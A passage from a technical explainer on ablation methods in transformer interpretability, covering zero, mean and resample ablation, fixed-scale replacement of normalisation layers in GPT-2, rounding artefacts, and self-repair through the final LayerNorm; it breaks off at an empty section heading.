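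Training doesn't control how a model responds to such a value, so the effect on performance may be arbitrary. For example, a model that predicts a number might happen to give higher answers whenever one component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then make predictions worse on inputs where the model normally guesses too high, so the component would look useful, but improve them on inputs where it normally guesses too low. The component could be irrelevant to both groups of inputs.

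Replacing a module's output with a constant also removes variation that the model may depend on. Suppose dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has taught a model to use a backup module whenever the main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main module activates the backup, so performance barely changes and the main module appears to do nothing. Resampling instead replaces the main module's output with plausible but wrong values, so the backup stays inactive and performance falls.

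The two positions lead to different conclusions about this last example. By Li and Janson's standard, zero ablation gives the right answer, because the model can do almost as well without the main module, and the extra harm from resampling is spoofing. But the intact model does use the main module, and only resampling reveals that. No single replacement value shows both whether a model needs a component and whether it uses that component.

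In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that the ablation partly defines the task under study. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its correct algorithm is known exactly. For each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection appears essential, but resampling replaces the positions with identical ones, so it appears unnecessary. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network because they used resampling, while the reference answer assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference answer to assume resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

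For the task with Mary and John, they recommend zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next. Mean ablation suits a researcher who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know how the model predicts the right name.

Miller and colleagues also re-examined the best-known circuit for this task. Its original evaluation reported that the circuit alone preserved 87% of the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, but under other reasonable procedures the figure could exceed 100% or fall below zero. Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, and the mean-ablation score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. A mean-ablation result is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs used to compute the mean.

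### Two comparisons from 2026

A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from Google, shows how switching from zero to mean ablation can overturn a finding. The experiment studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after "A B … A". It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. One of these features responded to such repetitions. Zeroing the output of one attention head in the feature's layer reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a circuit linking that one head to the feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%, and no head in that layer changed the activation by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

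Zero and mean ablation differ only in whether they remove the head's average output, so the 57% drop must depend on removing that average. The average may make a real, constant contribution to the feature, or its absence may have disturbed the activations in some other way. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covered only one layer of one model with artificial sequences. In another case the two methods agreed, and ablating a different head reduced a different feature by about 30% with both.

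*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) ran a much larger test, using circuits extracted for six tasks from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Changing the ablation method made little difference. Zeroing the heads and MLPs in one task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as zeroing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

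They then repeated the main experiments with mean ablation, averaging over altered prompts that called for a different answer. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 in the main setting. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they had selected the neurons. The conclusions held in both cases, although some numbers changed noticeably. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, ablating a neuron circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size. The difference was 49% of the model's original accuracy under the first method and 36% under mean ablation.

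The design of the study may explain some of this stability. Its conclusions come from comparing ablations of the same kind, so general harm from the replacement value would tend to affect both sides. When a claim about a single head rests on one drop in performance, there is no second ablation to offset that harm.

A severe collapse is especially hard to interpret without a comparison of this kind. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed roughly five to ten attention heads at a time in two reasoning models. When they zeroed heads from a circuit for trivia questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on four mathematics and science benchmarks, which had ranged from 18.6 to 66.2, all fell to zero. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on two of the four and declined slightly on the others. The smaller model's collapse could mean either that it depended on those heads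 for everything it did or that zeroing them disrupted its computation more generally.

### Overwriting a normalisation layer's output

A well-chosen replacement can reduce spoofing when the ablated component is a head or an MLP, but even the best replacement for a normalisation layer's output also removes everything the next sublayer receives about the text.

Zero-ablating the normalisation layer before an attention or MLP sublayer in LLaMA has the same effect as zeroing the whole sublayer, because LLaMA is a pre-norm model with no biases in these sublayers. When the input to attention is zero, every query, key and value is zero. The attention weights become uniform, but the values they average are all zero, so attention adds nothing to the residual stream. The gated MLP also adds nothing, because it multiplies two projections that are both zero. The loss might rise sharply, but the increase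 would measure the importance of attention or the MLP, not of normalisation itself.

GPT-2 has biases, so each sublayer still adds a fixed vector regardless of the text. Attention adds $W_O b_V + b_O$ at every position, where $b_V$ and $b_O$ are the value and output biases and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The MLP adds $W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}$.

These constants also depend on how the researcher writes the model. In the original GPT-2, overwriting the LayerNorm output with zeros also erases the learned bias $\beta$, so the next linear step returns only its own bias $c$. If the researcher folds $\beta$ into the next step, zeroing the layer leaves $W\beta + c$. The two versions make identical predictions when intact, but zero ablation can give them different losses. Mean and resample ablation don't have this problem, because a linear step with a bias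 turns the average of its inputs into the average of its outputs, whether or not $\beta$ has been folded into it.

Mean ablation can also give the sublayer an unusually short input vector. Before the gain and bias are applied, every vector that LayerNorm or RMSNorm returns has almost the same length, but the vectors point in different directions, so their mean is shorter. For example, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have a root mean square of 1, but their mean, (1, 0, 0, −1), has a root mean square of 0.71. The mean over thousands of varied tokens could be much shorter still. The normalisation layer never produces a vector that short, so feeding one to the sublayer could itself cause breakage.

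Mean-ablating the normalisation layer isn't equivalent to mean-ablating the sublayer, because the sublayer's average input doesn't produce its average output. Suppose a GELU neuron receives −2 half the time and 2 the other half. It returns about −0.05 and 1.95, which average 0.95. If its input is replaced with the mean, 0, it returns 0.

Resample ablation shows most directly that an ablation can do damage without removing normalisation. It replaces the layer's output with the same layer's output on some other text, so the next weights still receive a properly normalised vector of typical length. The sublayer then computes a reasonable response to the wrong text, so the loss will probably rise.

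Optimal ablation is the mildest version of the same test. If the researcher feeds the sublayer one constant at all positions, its output is also constant, with the input chosen to make that output least harmful. Optimising the sublayer's output directly would do at least as well, because it allows every constant the sublayer can produce and others that it can't. The measured damage is therefore an upper limit on the damage from optimally ablating the sublayer.

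Zeroing the output of GPT-2's final normalisation layer illustrates the problem. The unembedding matrix has no bias, so every logit becomes zero and the loss is that of uniform guessing, ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8. This is 7.7 higher than GPT-2 Small's usual loss of 3.1, but the 10.8 depends only on the size of the vocabulary. A larger or untrained GPT-2 would have the same loss after this ablation. So would an LN-free GPT-2, in which a fixed linear map replaces the final normalisation layer, if the map's output were zeroed. That model doesn't normalise at this point, so the 7.7 can't be the value of normalising.

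A better constant would reduce the loss without making the test more relevant. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens and one makes up 90% of the text. Zeroing the logits gives a loss of 0.69, while the best constant prediction, 90% and 10%, gives 0.33. In GPT-2, optimal ablation of the final layer would similarly push the model towards common tokens, whatever the text.

Overwriting a post-norm layer's output is more destructive, because the output is the residual stream itself. Setting it to the same constant at every position stops all information about the text from getting past that point. In BERT, doing this to any one LayerNorm in its blocks would make the final prediction independent of the text.

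The comparison with a fixed linear map applies to every normalisation layer in the network. If a researcher replaced a layer with such a map and then overwrote the map's output, the next sublayer would lose access to the text in the same way. To test the effect of normalisation itself, a researcher has to preserve the vector's direction and ablate only the scale statistic.

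## Replacing the measured scale with a constant

Fixed-scale replacement divides every token's vector by the same constant instead of a scale measured for each token. This amounts to mean ablation of the scale statistic alone, rather than of the layer's whole output. The next weights still receive each token's vector pointing in its usual direction, and close to its usual length if the constant is well chosen.

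In Li and Janson's terms, this ablation deletes no information, because the scale statistic can be computed from a vector that the next weights still receive. Those weights now also receive the vector's length, which the intact layer removed. Any damage must therefore come from the missing division itself or from weights that respond badly to inputs of the wrong length.

### Two formulas for the constant

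Baroni and colleagues call their replacement layer FakeLN:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{BS}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sigma_{b,s}.$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation of the vector for token $s$ in sequence $b$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the plain average over a batch of $B$ sequences with $S$ tokens each.

A mean ablation could also reasonably use the average of $1/\sigma$, since the layer multiplies each vector by $1/\sigma$. This gives a different constant from averaging $\sigma$ and then inverting it. For standard deviations of 2 and 8, the average is 5, so FakeLN multiplies by 0.2. The average multiplier in the intact layer is (0.5 + 0.125)/2 ≈ 0.31.

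Kanavalau and colleagues choose the multiplier by least squares. Their layer, TaperNorm, changes gradually during training from ordinary normalisation to a fixed scale, and they wanted the two versions to agree as closely as possible when the change began. Writing $\bar x = x - \mu$ for the centred vector, their constant for LayerNorm is

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}\left\| \gamma\odot\frac{\bar x}{\sigma} - c\,\gamma\odot\bar x \right\|^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\gamma\odot\bar x\|^2/\sigma\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\gamma\odot\bar x\|^2\big]}.$$

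Expanding the square gives a quadratic in $c$, $\mathbb{E}[\|\gamma\odot\bar x\|^2/\sigma^2] - 2c\,\mathbb{E}[\|\gamma\odot\bar x\|^2/\sigma] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}[\|\gamma\odot\bar x\|^2]$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the ratio above.

The constant $c^*$ is a weighted average of $1/\sigma$, in which each token's weight is the squared length of its vector after the gain. Long vectors therefore count far more than short ones. If every gain is one, $\|\bar x\|^2$ equals $d\sigma^2$ (ignoring $\varepsilon$), and the equivalent divisor is

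$$\frac{1}{c^*} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}.$$

When the gains are one, the least-squares divisor is at least as large as the plain average, and the gap between them widens as the scale statistic varies more between tokens.

### How one long vector distorts the constant

Suppose three ordinary tokens have standard deviations of 4, 5 and 6, and the first token in the text has a standard deviation of 60. The table shows each vector's length after the division, relative to its length in the intact model. The last column gives the average squared error, scaled so that replacing every vector with zeros gives an error of 1.

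| Divisor | Ordinary tokens | First token | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.75 (plain average) | 0.21, 0.27, 0.32 | 3.2 | 1.61 |
| 49.0 (least squares) | 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.62 |
| 5 for ordinary tokens, 60 for the first | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The plain average shrinks the ordinary tokens to between a fifth and a third of their normal length, leaves the first token more than three times too long, and gives a larger squared error than using zeros. Least squares lowers the error by fitting the first token, which carries 3,600/3,677 = 98% of the weight, but it shrinks the ordinary tokens to about a tenth of their normal length. A model predicting text from those tokens could well perform worse with the least-squares constant than with the plain average, because the smallest squared error doesn't necessarily give the smallest loss. Using one constant for the first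 token and another for the rest solves the problem almost completely.

The first token affects the constant less when the text is long. In GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary token's standard deviation is about 11 in the middle of the network and the first token's is about 112. Over a 1,024-token sequence, the plain average is 11.1 and the least-squares divisor is 12.0 (again with gains of one), and either suits the ordinary tokens. Over a 16-token prompt, they are 17.3 and 51.8, which would shrink ordinary tokens to 0.64 and 0.21 of their normal length. A constant computed from short prompts can therefore cause a lot of breakage unrelated to the missing adjustment. Even a constant computed from the longer sequence leaves the first token's vector nine or ten times too long.

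The right constant also changes when other parts of the model change. Baroni and colleagues found that the average standard deviation drifted during fine-tuning, so they recomputed it on every batch and fixed it only when they replaced the layer. For the two largest GPT-2 models, they smoothed the estimate over successive batches. Even without fine-tuning, fixing the scale in an early layer alters the residual stream, so an average measured in the intact model may no longer match what a later layer would compute.

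A badly chosen constant does the most harm when the model isn't fine-tuned afterwards. Fine-tuning can adjust the gain $\gamma$ to compensate. For example, doubling every entry of $\gamma$ cancels a divisor that is twice as large as it should be. But the same gain applies to every token, so it can't correct for differences in scale between tokens.

### The first token in GPT-2

The outlier in the example is realistic. Baroni and colleagues found that attention in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium lengthens the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600, which raises its standard deviation from about 16 to 112. A first-token constant measured before layer 3 would therefore be about seven times too small after it.

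Even one badly scaled token in a thousand can matter if it is the first, because many attention heads attend heavily to the first token. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token received at least 30% of the attention in 55.3% of heads, a pattern called an attention sink. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the first token, and all value vectors normally have the same length, then a first-token value vector that is ten times too long contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3 units to the output, against 0.7 for all the other tokens together. This happens at every position that attends to the first token. The first token's attention scores are also ten times too large.

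Heimersheim gave each layer two constants, which he measured on 16 prompts of web text. One was the average standard deviation at the first position, and the other was the average over the remaining positions. The end-of-text token, which separates documents in GPT-2's training data, also tends to have a large standard deviation. He divided its vectors by the first-position constant too, but found this necessary only on the value path. This was an approximation, since the two kinds of token may not have the same scale, and he suggested measuring separate averages on more data. It may have worked because almost any larger divisor is better than the constant for the remaining positions.

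With two constants, the layer isn't yet a single affine map, because its divisor still depends on the token's position and identity, though no longer on the vector's length. Heimersheim therefore removed the special cases for position and identity later in fine-tuning. In four of his five runs he dropped each special case in all blocks at once, and in the fifth he went layer by layer. Baroni and colleagues used a single constant from the beginning. To make the vectors suit it, they added a penalty during fine-tuning for standard deviations that differed between tokens.

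### The immediate damage in GPT-2 Small

Even with these precautions, fixing a scale raises the loss at first. In early runs on GPT-2 Small, the loss started at about 3.0 (a perplexity of 20), and each replacement raised it to about 3.5 (33) and occasionally to around 5 (about 150). Changing too much at once raised the loss to about 8 (near 3,000), and the model then usually failed to recover. Heimersheim also reports that fine-tuning restored the model after spikes to about 20, so the height of a spike doesn't reliably predict whether the damage is permanent.

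These jumps come from a fine-tuned GPT-2, not the original. Heimersheim first fine-tuned the model for 50 to 200 steps with its normalisation intact, then replaced the layers while training continued. By the time he reached a given layer, the weights had partly adjusted to the earlier replacements. Fixing the same layer's scale in the original GPT-2 could raise the loss by more or by less.

In one of his runs, he fixed the scales of all 24 normalisation layers inside the blocks together at step 50, but kept the separate constants for first and end-of-text tokens until step 200 and left the final layer normalising until step 300. This model recovered, although its loss never fell below 3.1. The contrast with the runs that fixed every scale at once and never recovered suggests that the unusual tokens, or the final layer, cause much of the collapse. But no published run changes only one of these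 conditions, so the evidence can't separate their effects.

### Differences between layers

In a pre-norm block, a single normalisation layer supplies the input to attention's queries, keys and values. A researcher can compute the layer's output twice, once with the measured scale and once with the constant, and send one version to the queries and keys and the other to the values. This shows which of the two paths is more sensitive to the constant.

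In the early runs on GPT-2 Small, the layers before the MLPs were usually the easiest to fix. The query and key path was moderately difficult, and the value path was much harder. Fixing the value path only worked once the first-token constant also applied to end-of-text tokens. This fits the arithmetic of attention, because only oversized value vectors can inflate a head's output without limit.

Baroni and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since their largest loss spikes came from the MLP layers and both attention paths produced only small ones. The order of replacement may explain the disagreement, because they always replaced the MLP layers first, when the standard deviations still varied most between tokens. The penalty on that variation fell quickly early in fine-tuning, so the constant was probably a better match for every token by the time they reached attention. But exploding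 gradients, which can ruin a training run, occurred most often while they were replacing the layers on the value path.

Order matters most for the final layer. Fixing its scale last raised the loss only slightly in the early runs, while fixing it first caused a much larger jump. In one run that started with the final layer, the loss rose very high and was still 3.138 after 400 steps, though that run had also skipped the initial fine-tuning. This is probably because an intact final layer rescales the stream from the altered blocks, which keeps the logits at a sensible size. Once its divisor is constant, every later change in the stream's length carries through to the logits.

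The order among the MLP layers mattered less. Replacing one every ten steps in several different orders gave different losses along the way but similar losses at the end. The jump in loss at each replacement therefore depends on what the researcher had already changed, so ranking layers by the size of their jumps would partly rank them by their place in the schedule.

### The mismatch that a good constant leaves

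According to Heimersheim, the scale statistic varies little between inputs except at the first and end-of-text tokens. Suppose, then, that a well-chosen constant leaves every vector at the other tokens between 0.8 and 1.2 times its normal length, and let $\rho_i = \sigma_i/\bar\sigma$ be this ratio at token $i$. An attention score then changes from $s_{ij}$ to $\rho_i\rho_j s_{ij}$, which is between 0.64 and 1.44 times its old value. For example, suppose a query has a ratio of 1, and two keys with ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 score 1.0 and 0.5 in the intact model. The new scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and the attention weights shift from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.55 and 0.45. The head still blends the two tokens, whereas deleting the layer could put nearly all the weight on one of them.

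The MLP's errors shrink similarly. Raising a GELU input by 20%, from 1.0 to 1.2, raises the output by 26%, from 0.84 to 1.06. At the final layer, a ratio of 0.8 or 1.2 acts as a mild temperature change. For three tokens with logits of 3, 2 and 0 and accurate probabilities, it raises the average loss from 0.714 to about 0.723. Deleting the layer when the standard deviation was 4.47 raised the loss to 1.64.

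No choice of constant can remove this error entirely. With gains of one, the smallest average squared error that any single divisor can achieve is

$$1 - \frac{(\mathbb{E}[\sigma])^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

again relative to replacing the vectors with zeros. For standard deviations of 4, 5 and 6 this is 2.6%. With the outlier of 60 included it is 62%, the figure for least squares in the table.

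Small errors can also build up when every scale is fixed, because no later layer divides out a change in the residual stream's length. The same 20% error could therefore do far more damage across a whole network than in one layer.

The damage that remains with a good constant is still a mixture of breakage and functional effect. Before the gain and bias, the intact layer gives every vector practically the same length, so the next weights were never trained on even a 20% deviation. Some of the damage may come from this new variation in length, and some from losing an adjustment that the model used. Fixing the scale causes much less breakage than deleting the layer, but it still causes some. Freezing each token's scale at its value from an intact run would avoid the mismatch in an otherwise unchanged model, but it would also restore the adjustment under test.

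### Whether mean subtraction matters

FakeLN keeps LayerNorm's mean subtraction, whereas replacing the layer with the identity removes it unless the researcher has folded it into other weights. Losing this step could in principle add to the damage from deletion. However, *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the mean is already close to zero in most models.

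Subtracting the mean from a vector's entries removes the vector's component along the uniform vector, $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. If the angle between the two vectors is $\theta$, that component makes up $\cos^2\theta$ of the original vector's squared length, which is zero at 90 degrees and only 0.12% at 88 degrees.

Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven pretrained models and measured the angle between the hidden vectors and the uniform direction just before each normalisation layer. In four of the five models with LayerNorm, all except GPT-2 XL, the angle already averaged about 90 degrees, with very little spread. It was also close to 90 degrees in the two Llama models, which use RMSNorm and never subtract a mean. The researchers then trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch, at sizes from 70 million to a billion parameters, once with each kind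 of normalisation. The angle averaged about 90 degrees at every checkpoint, and angles to randomly chosen directions were much the same. Two unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the uniform direction appears to have no special role.

The study measured geometry, but it didn't delete the mean subtraction and record the loss. Even a small mean component could have a disproportionate effect, because LayerNorm always removes it before applying the gain and bias, so training didn't fit the next weights to handle it. The exception also matters because GPT-2 XL is the only original GPT-2 model in the sample, and most removal experiments use that family. Folding the mean subtraction into the weights that write to the residual stream is the safe course for GPT-2, because it preserves the subtraction exactly.

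### Rounding errors that look like damage

Rounding can make a model's logits differ before and after folding, even though folding is algebraically exact. The differences can be large enough to be mistaken for a real effect.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, worked with a model the size of GPT-2 Small that had modified attention and activation functions. He replaced all 25 LayerNorms with fixed-scale maps during fine-tuning, then folded each map into the weights that followed. When he first compared the models before and after folding, their outputs differed substantially. The two models computed the same function, but their intermediate steps rounded differently in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring values are 0.5 apart, so rounding can move a value by up to 0.25.

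Somani then folded the weights in 64-bit arithmetic, compared the outputs in 32-bit arithmetic, and found that the apparent damage had come entirely from the number format. The largest difference in any logit was 0.000066, the top-ranked token was always the same, and the validation loss differed by 0.000037.

The way software stores a fixed scale can cause more severe failures that look like ablation effects. Standard GPT-2 code always divides by $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\varepsilon}$, where $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the vector's entries, and has no option to divide by a constant instead. The published LN-free GPT-2 therefore sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{12}$, which makes the divisor practically $10^6$ for every token, and makes the gains a million times larger to compensate. TransformerLens overwrites $\varepsilon$ when it loads a model. Unless the user restores it, the layers divide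 by each token's own standard deviation again but keep the enlarged gains, and the model fails for a reason unrelated to removing normalisation.

A researcher can catch both problems by first running the folded model with its measured scales still in place. The folded model's loss should match the original's almost exactly, and any gap shows how much of a later rise in loss could be numerical error.

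## Scale changes caused by ablating another component

A normalisation layer can distort an ablation study even when the researcher does not modify the layer. Ablating an attention head usually changes the norm of the residual stream, so the next normalisation layer scales the other components' outputs by a different factor.

Suppose a head writes (4, 0, 0, 2) and the rest of the model writes (3, −1, 1, 5). The table shows the output of RMSNorm with a gain of one before and after zeroing the head.

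| | Stream | Divisor | Normalised vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | (7, −1, 1, 7) | 5 | (1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4) |
| Head zeroed, scale measured afresh | (3, −1, 1, 5) | 3 | (1, −0.33, 0.33, 1.67) |
| Head zeroed, scale kept at 5 | (3, −1, 1, 5) | 5 | (0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 1) |

The head wrote nothing to the second and third entries, yet both grow by two thirds when it is ablated. The fourth entry rises from 1.4 to 1.67 even though the head had added 2 to it, because the layer now scales up the remaining 5 by more than the head used to add. If that entry were the logit of the correct token, the head would seem to have been lowering it.

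### Self-repair through the final LayerNorm

Ablating a component that looks important often does less harm than expected, because later parts of the network compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and they first looked for its causes in attention heads and MLPs. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) introduced the idea of compensation through LayerNorm by showing that the final normalisation layer can also cause self-repair.

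Rushing and Nanda start with a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token when the final normalisation scale is held at its intact value. If nothing downstream changed, ablating the head would change the logit by the change in its direct effect, $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$. They define self-repair as the difference, $\Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. When a head has a positive direct effect and the difference is negative, later components are doing worse because of the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't study it further.

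Heads in the last block of a Pythia model, one of a family of open language models, make the role of LayerNorm easy to isolate. Attention and the MLP work side by side in these models, so only the final normalisation layer and the unembedding come after the last block's heads. Write $S$ for the final scale in the intact run and $S'$ for the final scale in the ablated run. Before the division, the correct token's score is $S \cdot \mathrm{logit}$, and the ablation changes it by $S \cdot \Delta\mathrm{DE}$. Dividing the new total by $S'$ and subtracting the old logit gives

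$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

The first term amplifies the whole existing logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution, so even a small change in scale can matter. Suppose the logit is 10 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. If the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. It falls by 0.025 if the ratio is 1.05, and rises by 0.07 if the ratio is 1.06.

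Ratios above one are common because deleting a head's output tends to shorten the stream. Let $c$ be the head's output and $r$ everything else in the stream. Deleting $c$ lowers the squared length by $2\,r\cdot c + \|c\|^2$, which shortens the stream unless $r\cdot c$ is sufficiently negative. Resampling replaces $c$ with a vector of roughly the same length, which restores the $\|c\|^2$ term but not the alignment with $r$. Mean ablation falls between the two because the average output is usually shorter than a typical one.

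Rushing and Nanda's measurements fit this account. They ablated one last-block head in Pythia-160M over a million tokens and kept the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded one on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. For another head in the same block, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three methods produced similar ratios.

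How much rescaling appears to compensate for an ablation depends on the performance measure. The compensation can look large in the correct token's logit but nearly vanish in the difference between two close logits, because rescaling multiplies every logit. For example, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but widens the gap between that logit and a logit of 9 by only 0.02.

### The 30% figure

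For heads in earlier blocks, later heads and MLPs can react as well. Rushing and Nanda therefore split self-repair into three parts:

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta\mathrm{DE}_h + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta\mathrm{DE}_m + \text{LayerNorm part}.$$

They measured how the direct effects of the later heads and MLPs changed, again with the intact scale, and attributed the remainder to the final LayerNorm. For each token, they divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect and clipped the result to between 0% and 100%. The average for the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects was around 30% across many layers and models.

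The cap keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the average, since the raw ratios are very noisy. But it also biases the average upward, because negative values count as zero. If the LayerNorm part were −50% of the direct effect on half the tokens and +50% on the others, the true average would be zero and the capped average 25%, so noise alone can produce a sizeable positive figure. The measured scale ratios are better evidence that the effect is real, at least for the heads they cover. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate, and note that it could partly reflect LayerNorm's contribution exceeding the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases.

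The paper also describes the 30% both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of self-repair, which are different measures. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5, total self-repair is 0.3 and LayerNorm accounts for 0.15 of that self-repair, then LayerNorm's share is 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair. The calculation in the paper's appendix uses the direct effect.

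Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose. They came to see the part of this self-repair that comes from LayerNorm as a side effect of ablation changing the length of the residual stream. They suggested that researchers either freeze LayerNorm while ablating or avoid zero ablation.

### Freezing the scale

To freeze the scale, a researcher runs the intact model on a text and records the scale of every normalisation layer at every token. For GPT-2 Small and a 1,024-token text, that is 25 × 1,024 = 25,600 numbers. The researcher then ablates the component and runs the same text again, with each layer dividing by its recorded scale at each token instead of computing a new one. If the ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another text, as in resampling, the recorded scales should still come from the original text.

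Before the ablated run, the researcher should replay the recorded scales with nothing ablated. The replay is mathematically equivalent to running the ordinary model, so the logits should match. A mismatch would suggest a bug in the code, such as scales applied at the wrong positions, which could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the ablation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this control in a study of backup heads. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because other heads take over. Earlier research had identified eight of these backups. Gong and colleagues tried to find them automatically by ablating each remaining head twice, first in the intact model and then with the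 three main heads already removed. They ranked the heads by how much their effect on the model's output grew between the first ablation and the second.

They scored the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5, and their method reached 0.941. But normalisation could also explain the growth. Removing three heads could reduce the norm of the residual stream, and normalisation in later layers would then amplify all the remaining heads, whether or not they were backups.

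Gong and colleagues recorded the scales of every LayerNorm and confirmed that replaying them reproduced the intact model's logits to within 0.001. The AUC rose to 0.983 when they froze the scales during the ablations, and was 0.978 when they also froze LayerNorm's mean subtraction.

| | Scales free | Scales frozen |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for finding the eight backups | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| Average growth of the backups' effects | 0.076 | 0.062 |
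| Average growth of the other heads' effects | −0.001 | −0.030 |

With the scale frozen, the backup heads kept about 81% of their growth, so rescaling contributed about a fifth of that growth but did not create the backup signal. The other heads lost more, which widened the gap between the two groups' averages from 0.077 to 0.092. Rescaling had been adding growth throughout the model, making the backups harder to pick out.

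The heads' direct contributions suggest the same conclusion. After the main heads were removed, the backups' combined contribution to the right name's lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Gong and colleagues calculated each figure with the final scale from its own run, so rescaling could have inflated the second figure. But rescaling could explain the whole rise only if the scale fell to about a third of its intact value.

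The frozen-scale test covers one circuit in one small model, and its default intervention is zero ablation, which tends to change the stream's length most. Mean ablation with the scales left free also raised the AUC, to 0.974. A replacement that changes the length less may therefore remove some of the same interference as freezing the scales, although mean and zero ablation also differ in other ways.

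### Attribution with a cached scale

Researchers also freeze the scale when they don't ablate anything. In direct logit attribution, they divide one component's output by the final scale from the intact run and multiply it by the unembedding to get the component's contribution to each logit. Because the scale is fixed, the contributions of all the components add up to the logits (apart from constant biases), which makes the method popular for breaking a prediction into parts.

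Baroni and colleagues compared this with subtracting the component's output $c$ from the final stream $r$ and letting the last LayerNorm measure the scale again:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\,W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)\,W_U, \qquad \mathrm{DLA}(c) = \mathrm{LN}_{\mathrm{cached}}(c)\,W_U.$$

The terminology is confusing, because Baroni and colleagues reserve "direct effect" for the version in which the scale can change, whereas Rushing and Nanda use it for the version with the scale fixed. The two quantities are connected by the same algebra as before:

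$$\mathrm{DE} = \left(1-\frac{S}{S'}\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\mathrm{DLA}.$$

In the example at the start of this section, direct logit attribution attributes 2/5 = 0.4 on the fourth entry to the head. The version with a free scale gives 1.4 − 1.67 = −0.27, which has the opposite sign.

Baroni and colleagues ran the comparison on every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and looking only at the correct token's logit. They calculated the error by dividing the average absolute gap between the two measures by the average absolute direct effect. The error was 49% in the original model, 58% in a copy fine-tuned with its normalisation intact, and 0% in the LN-free model. The uncertainty ranges of the first two figures overlap heavily, so there is little sign that ordinary fine-tuning made the error worse.

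The zero follows from the algebra, because $S$ and $S'$ are equal and the two formulas coincide once the final layer divides by a constant. The 49% is the informative result, since it shows how far a change in one number per token can move a head's apparent contribution. Whether it counts as an error depends on the question. Direct logit attribution gives the wrong estimate of what happens when a head's output is removed and the layer's scale changes in response, but it correctly describes the head's share of the logits at the intact model's scale.

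### Freezing the scale in gradients

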